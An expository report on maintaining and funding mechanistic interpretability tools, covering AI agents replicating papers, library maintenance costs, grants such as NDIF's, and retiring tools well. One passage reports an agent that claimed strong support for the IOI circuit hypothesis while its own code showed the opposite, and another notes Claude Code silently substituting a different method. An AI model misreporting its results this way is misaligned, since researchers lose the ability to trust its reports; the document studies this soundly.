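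Mechanist has a library of 32 interpretability methods, each with working code, instructions and a list of common failures. When one experiment needed a method called Recursive Feature Machines, Mechanist used it, but Claude Code substituted a different steering method. Claude Code also used a fixed steering strength, while Mechanist tuned it on separate data. Mechanist has other advantages, including an agent that checks results, so the library may not account for the whole difference between them. But the example suggests that agents benefit from shared, tested tools much as people do.

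A third system, AI Scientist, did worst. It used much of its fixed budget dealing with missing dependencies and unusual file layouts, which left many runs with only a minimal experiment. Agents can therefore lose time to the same installation problems as human researchers.

In machine learning more broadly, AI agents have reproduced results more often when the original code was available. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% for papers without trained models and 15% for papers without code. Papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons, so missing code might not explain all of the difference.

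Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents didn't fail for lack of computing power. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

None of the four models was among the strongest available, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) got better results with stronger models in social science. They had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 papers that people had already shown to be reproducible. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original margin of error just over 70% of the time. That accuracy may be enough to check the direction of a finding, but the error rate is high for a measuring tool.

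### When the agent already knows the answer

An obvious way to test a new tool is to repeat a famous result, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but this test can fail with an AI agent because the agent may already know the result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what the parts of known circuits do. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their functions from memory.

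The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether it was using its evidence at all. Its accuracy barely changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, the agent either still detected the pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory. In both cases, an agent could reach the published answer with a tool that badly distorted the numbers.

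Bai and colleagues found that an agent replicating the IOI work reported strong support for the original hypothesis, even though its own results contradicted it. Its code showed that the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 87% in the original paper. This means that, on average, the supposed circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. They suspect that the agent had memorised the published finding.

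The published answer may also be wrong. A head in another model, Pythia-160M, had been labeled in published work as a "previous-token head", meaning that it looks at the word or word fragment just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 texts and found that the head looked mostly at the previous token in only 42% of cases. An accurate new tool could therefore fail a test that treated the old label as correct.

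Even with a working tool, AI agents can still struggle with interpretation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave ten agents the same tested interface to an SAE with 131,072 features. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, an agent had to write test sentences and find the feature that best matched the concept. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6.

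The agents came close to the experts at finding features that responded to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9). They did much worse at finding features that could change what the model wrote. For this, another language model rated how strongly the output expressed the concept, from 0 to 4, and the score was

100 × max(0, (F − max(B, R)) / 4)

where F is the average rating when the researchers strengthen the chosen feature, B is the rating without any change, and R is the rating after a random change of the same size. If F is 2.0, B is 0.4 and R is 0.8, the score is 30. The best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. Tan and colleagues report that agents often misread their own measurements, which a better-written tool would not necessarily prevent.

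### One method, many private versions

Anthropic didn't release code for its emotion paper, so researchers who wanted to study other models had to write their own. Besides Goldfine's draft, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats part of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) covers 21 emotions in twelve small models, and its subtitle includes "methodological confounds".

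Independent versions can expose mistakes, as the rewrite of ROME did. But if two of these studies disagree, the cause could be the models, the choice of emotions or the code. A reader can tell these causes apart only by running one version of the code on both models. When every team has an agent write a private tool, there are more versions to compare, and each is well understood by fewer people.

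Lin and colleagues praise the low cost of new tools but then add that the results "are not easily discoverable nor organized". Their answer is Interpretability Explorer, a public directory where anyone can add tools, papers and replications. It should make duplicates easier to find, but it can't show which of two programs gives the right number.

New tools meant to reduce the confusion also add to it. In the README for InterpKit, Davide Zani calls the field's tools fragmented and offers a single interface for any Hugging Face model. InterpKit has its own commands for activation patching, steering and finding circuits, so researchers now have another version of each to choose from, though it does accept models loaded in TransformerLens and translate between the two sets of layer names.

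AI agents themselves use shared tools. Haklay and colleagues built their agent's tools with TransformerLens. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker says the field suits AI agents partly because it already has many toolkits. If agents run more experiments than people could, a hidden fault in a common library will affect more results, and fixing it will be more valuable.

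### Help or extra work for maintainers?

AI-written contributions could help maintainers or overwhelm them, depending largely on how much of the checking a machine can do. When Meyer took over TransformerLens in 2024, the project had plenty of proposed changes but nobody with time to review them, so writing changes faster would have added to the backlog.

Bun has found a manageable way to use AI-written fixes. An automatic tester feeds unusual inputs to parts of the program and sends any failure to Claude, which proposes a fix and a way to reproduce the fault. People then review the proposals, of which there had been only about 15 after 100 billion test runs. But Bun has a paid team, and each proposal comes with a demonstrated fault, which volunteer maintainers can't count on strangers to provide.

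Adapters for TransformerLens are a promising use of AI drafts because every new adapter must go through the library's verification suite. If a draft's outputs differ from the original model's, a maintainer can reject it without reading it closely. A new method for scoring circuits is harder to check because it may run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. AI can save the contributor time in drafting it, but the maintainer still has to review it closely.

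### What researchers can safely throw away

Age and popularity matter less here than whether anyone could tell that a replacement was wrong.

| Software | How to detect a bad replacement | Safe to treat as disposable? |
|---|---|---|
| A chart or web page for one paper | Compare it with the saved data | Yes |
| A script for one experiment | Test it on a small case with a known answer | Yes, after saving the exact code and results |
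| An old tool that someone has ported | Run both versions on the same inputs | Yes, once they agree |
| An adapter for one architecture | Compare outputs with the original model and test each hook | The draft is, but the tested version should be shared |
| A general library for reading and changing activations | Run a broad test suite that somebody keeps up to date | No |
| A score that researchers or auditors use to compare models | Compare it with an agreed reference version | No |

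Most abandoned tools probably belong in the first two rows, so AI has made their abandonment much less harmful. The last two rows contain few programs, but many results depend on them. AI can still reduce the work of maintaining those programs by drafting repairs and tests, which might let one maintainer do the work of several.

Even if code is "disposable" in the sense that nobody has to maintain it, researchers should still keep it. A saved prompt is a poor substitute, because an agent may write a different program the next time, and the same model may not be available. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, US export controls took Fable, the model behind the Bun rewrite, out of service for a time. A researcher who had kept only the prompt would have had to wait or use another model to regenerate the code.

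## What keeps a research tool alive, and what does it cost?

Few interpretability tools need permanent maintenance, and the general libraries that do can be cheap to maintain. At the rate in the 2025 TransformerLens appeal, one maintainer costs $60,000 a year. Other tools rely on a host organisation, a public grant or a company. If none of these is available, the developers can still retire the tool properly and leave a working copy.

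| Arrangement | Example | Known cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid maintainer | TransformerLens | $60,000 a year at the 2025 rate | Money often comes a few months at a time |
| Host organisation | Decode Research | Unknown | Each library may still depend on one person |
| Public facility | NDIF, which develops NNsight | About $9 million over four years | The grant ends in April 2028 |
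| Company sponsor | Captum | Unknown | The company may stop needing the tool |
| Planned end | The SAE functions of TransformerLens | Probably a few days' work | No repairs and no new models |

### The price of one maintainer

Shared among the roughly 500 dependent repositories counted on Manifund, Meyer's $60,000 a year comes to $120 each. That would pay for two hours of a researcher's time at an assumed $60 an hour, so the maintainer is worth the money if the work saves each project at least two hours a year. In general, the break-even point is

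hours saved per project = C / (N × w)

where C is the yearly cost of maintenance, N is the number of repositories in active use and w is the cost of an hour of a researcher's time.

| Yearly cost | Repositories in active use | Cost per repository | Hours each must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 500 | $120 | 2 |
| $60,000 | 50 | $1,200 | 20 |
| $150,000 | 500 | $300 | 5 |
| $150,000 | 50 | $3,000 | 50 |

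The $150,000 rows are a guess at what an experienced engineer would cost an employer. Meyer's rate was low for someone with almost 15 years' experience, and it probably left out benefits and computing.

A maintainer could plausibly save each user two hours a year. In the biology study by Mangul and colleagues, when students had to go beyond the installation instructions, they spent an average of 70 extra minutes on each tool, so preventing two such problems a year would be enough. Saving 20 hours would mean preventing about 17, which is more than most projects are likely to have. With only 50 active users, the case for a maintainer therefore depends on bigger jobs, such as adding a new architecture or tracking down a silent fault like the one in Transformers 4.54.

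The number of active users is the least reliable figure in the calculation. The 500 repositories probably include some finished projects that will never need another repair, but the count leaves out private code and students who use the library on a course without publishing anything.

A maintainer also saves each researcher less time if an AI agent can repair a script in ten minutes, although the maintainer can use agents too. The calculation also leaves out the cost of wrong results. A researcher who spends three months following up a false measurement loses about 500 hours, or $30,000 at the same rate. Preventing two such mistakes a year would cover Meyer's pay.

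A tool also needs continued funding. Of the 38 open projects Yehudi and colleagues studied, 18 had a grant at some point during the year, and for eight of those the grant started, ended or did both in that time. According to *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024), company funds that let employees nominate projects typically offer small sums for a short time, such as $10,000 for one year. A grant of that size would pay for two months of Meyer's work.

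### Sharing a host

A host organisation can give several tools a shared account, a website and an audience. Decode Research, for example, hosts SAELens and circuit-tracer, and researchers can display what they find with these tools on Neuronpedia.

A host can also save other organisations from building a new website for each tool. OpenAI built Microscope as a separate website. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia had worked with OpenAI on a viewer for a new kind of model, which OpenAI had trained with most of its weights set to zero. The viewer is still a test version, but it is on a site whose owners already maintain similar pages.

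The libraries still seem to depend on very few people. The same announcement credits each library's update mainly to one person, Chanin for SAELens and Hanna for circuit-tracer. If either left, Decode Research would keep control of the repository but might have to find someone else who understood the code.

Hosts in other fields also handle money. NumFOCUS, a US charity, acts as fiscal sponsor for NumPy, pandas and other scientific libraries, so it can receive grants for projects that have no legal status of their own. In one round of software grants from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, six of the 32 successful proposals came from projects that NumFOCUS sponsors. These are some of the most widely used libraries in science, so they might have won grants without a sponsor. But a funder can't easily pay a GitHub account, and a small interpretability library could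 benefit from the same help.

### What $9 million buys

NNsight has much more funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $9 million to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers study the internals of large open models without running them on their own hardware.

The grant supports a shared computing service, the NNsight library and a national training programme. The service keeps large models loaded on graphics processors at the University of Illinois. A researcher writes an NNsight script on a laptop and sends it to the service, which runs it and returns the results.

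Sharing makes a big difference for the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so at two bytes each it needs 810 gigabytes of memory. An H200, one of the processors NDIF uses, has 141 gigabytes, so the model fills almost six of them before anyone runs an experiment. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that an experiment may take only a fraction of a second. Six processors reserved for one research group would be idle most of the time. NDIF lets many groups use the same loaded copy.

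The money also pays for staff. NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager, led by five professors. It works with a network of 63 universities and colleges on training. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes workshops for students and researchers across the country.

NDIF costs $2.25 million a year, 37 times as much as Meyer's work on TransformerLens, but most of what it provides is not library maintenance. The full cost may be higher, because the processors it uses belong to a separate NSF-funded computing centre.

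HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists the grant as running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF initially committed $1.6 million and had raised this to $6.2 million by August 2025, leaving about $2.8 million of the announced total still to be committed.

### After April 2028

A search found no published plan for NDIF after the grant ends. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, NDIF's director, Bau, asked the US government for "sustained funding for interpretability research initiatives such as NDIF", but no public record shows that the government has agreed.

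NDIF's computing may be easier to keep than its staff. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NDIF also uses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. This programme gives researchers access to computing and data, and NSF plans to turn it from a pilot into a lasting service. But that access would not pay the salaries of NNsight's three engineers.

NSF has grants for sustaining software after its first award. Researchers with NSF software grants discussed this follow-on funding at a 2024 meeting, and *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025) recommends changing its image from "end of funding" to a normal next step. In *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (2020), a collection of grantees' comments, one grantee asked for a small amount of money for regular maintenance after the main development was over. Another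 warned that nobody can guarantee software will still be available a few years after a project ends.

If NDIF closed, researchers could still run NNsight on their own computers. Those studying an eight-billion-parameter model might hardly notice at first, but studying Llama 3.1 405B would require at least six very expensive processors. NNsight would also need new maintainers to keep it compatible with the Transformers library as that library changes.

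### The European version

Researchers outside the United States need an American collaborator to use NDIF's computers. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small European counterpart that runs NDIF's software on eight graphics processors at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The team set it up as part of a master's programme, and 16 researchers from seven countries tried it in May and June 2025.

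By late June, daily requests to the server had peaked at more than 700, and most succeeded. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations, and models occasionally froze. About half of those who gave feedback estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, but few users responded.

The three main models needed all eight of the server's processors: five for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, two for an eight-billion-parameter version, and one for GPT-2 small. Different models could not share a processor, so GPT-2 small occupied one with 48 gigabytes of memory when it needed about a quarter of a gigabyte.

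By summer 2025, the universities had agreed to keep the servers running for selected pilot users. They were negotiating for a larger cluster and had applied for a grant to build interfaces that need no programming, but were still looking for long-term funding. It is unclear whether they have found it.

eDIF is useful evidence for NNsight's future even at this size, because it shows that another institution can run the NDIF service. But the team had advice from NDIF's staff, who might not be available after 2028.

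### When a company pays

Captum, which Facebook (now Meta) released, has outlasted most of the toolkits in the earlier comparison. Engineers who use such a tool at work can repair it during working hours, so it doesn't need donations or a research grant.

Companies usually maintain what they need, which may not be what outside researchers need. Meta stopped maintaining its LLM Transparency Tool, and Captum's users lost its visual interface.

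Several companies can share the cost instead. Osborne and colleagues describe scikit-learn, a machine learning library whose corporate sponsors pay into a consortium. The money helped employ full-time maintainers, and the arrangement balanced the companies' influence over the project. But in a survey of maintainers that Osborne and colleagues cite, only 12% found company payments to software foundations very useful.

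### Do funding programmes make software last longer?

A search found no evaluation that measured this directly. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* reviews one of the largest funding programmes for scientific software. The programme made 193 grants totalling $51.8 million, mostly to tools used in biomedical research. The average grant was about $268,000, enough to pay Meyer for more than four years.

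Grantees reported that the money helped them recruit contributors and improve their documentation. In Biohub's *How open source software is transforming biomedicine*, the developer Robert Haase says that his project no longer relies on single individuals or groups and "becomes sustainable". But the review's summary gives no figures for how long the projects lasted and doesn't compare them with projects without a grant. The programme also chose tools that many scientists already used, so these tools would probably have lasted longer than most even without the grants.

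The German government's Prototype Fund gave €12.3 million to 293 projects, or about €42,000 each. Roughly 60% continued development after the money ended. More than half had trouble finding further funding. Osborne and colleagues report no comparison group, so the 60% does not show whether the grants made projects last longer.

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compares the activity, not the lifespan, of 12 repositories supported by the Sovereign Tech Fund with that of 62 similar repositories the fund did not support. The 12 come from four projects, including the file-transfer program curl. The fund pays for specific work on widely used software through contracts of at least €50,000. Domenech Burin works for the German agency that runs it.

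The method uses the unfunded repositories to estimate how active each funded repository would have been without the money. It first finds patterns in the unfunded repositories' activity over time, then measures how closely each funded repository followed those patterns before its contract began. Continuing the patterns past that date gives the estimate, and the effect of funding is the difference between the repository's actual activity and this estimate.

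| Activity | Estimated change | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| New problem reports and requests | +249% | Yes |
| Code changes merged | +176% | Yes |
| Commits | +144% | Yes |
| Code changes proposed | +138% | Yes |
| Problem reports and requests closed | +127% | No |
| Contributors | +3% | No |
| Releases | −48% | No |

Domenech Burin warns against reading the percentages as precise, because the effects varied widely between projects. The drop in releases was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, but the method predicted releases poorly even before the funding began.

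The money apparently led the existing contributors to do more work without bringing in new ones. A fund should expect this if it pays a team to fix a list of faults, such as the 122 known bugs covered by curl's contract. The result is less encouraging for a library with one maintainer, which needs a second person who could take over.

The Chan Zuckerberg grantees may have had more success finding contributors because their programme also paid for community work, or they may just have given a more favourable account. Neither result shows that the projects will last longer. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found a lower rate of inactivity among projects with government participants, but this doesn't settle the question either, because those participants were identified by email address, which doesn't show who paid for the work.

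*Open Source Software Sustainability Models* (2019), a white paper from a US cancer research programme, lists five essentials for sustaining software: money, an unmet scientific need, a dedicated team, active users and a suitable licence. A donor who wants an interpretability library to survive could therefore use part of a grant to train a second maintainer, who would learn the library before taking it over, as Larson did with TransformerLens.

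Funding for this kind of work is growing, but not yet for interpretability. In May 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy announced $20 million to continue the Chan Zuckerberg programme's work (*Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery*, 2026). Grants can reach $250,000 for a specialised tool and $1 million for a widely used library. The first round is for the life sciences, so TransformerLens could be funded only in a later one.

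### How to end a tool well

Most small tools will never get a grant or a second maintainer, and many don't need either. Their developers can still spare users trouble by planning how to end support, as the TransformerLens developers did when they moved its SAE functions to SAELens.

A student who is about to leave a project could do the same for a whole tool in four steps:

1. **Name a successor.** Put it at the top of the README, with a short list of what users must change in their scripts. If there is no successor, write that instead.
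2. **Fix the dependency versions.** Record the exact versions that passed the last tests. A file that asks for "Transformers 4.53 or later" would also accept 4.54, which changed what Llama layers return.
3. **Deposit a copy.** Put the code in an archive that gives it a permanent identifier, such as Zenodo, together with a container, any trained networks the tool needs and one small experiment with its expected numbers.
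4. **State what no longer works.** List known faults, unsupported models and features that depend on a website or server.

The developer should archive the GitHub repository only after all this.

The small experiment is easy to leave out, but without it a later user can't tell whether the saved copy still gives the right answer. If the tool supports GPT-2 small, that model is a good choice because it is small enough to save with the code.

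A container makes the copy more likely to run, but does not guarantee it. When Heithoff and colleagues tried to move eDIF to another university's cluster, the cluster did not allow Docker, the container system that NDIF uses. They had to convert the main parts to a different system and rewrite some of the setup by hand. The cluster also had AMD processors instead of NVIDIA ones, which required further changes. A researcher in 2031 could face the same problems with a container from 2026, so the deposit should also include the plain code and the list of versions.

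Old dependencies also contain security flaws that nobody will fix, so anyone who reruns the saved copy should do it on an isolated machine. New work should use the successor.
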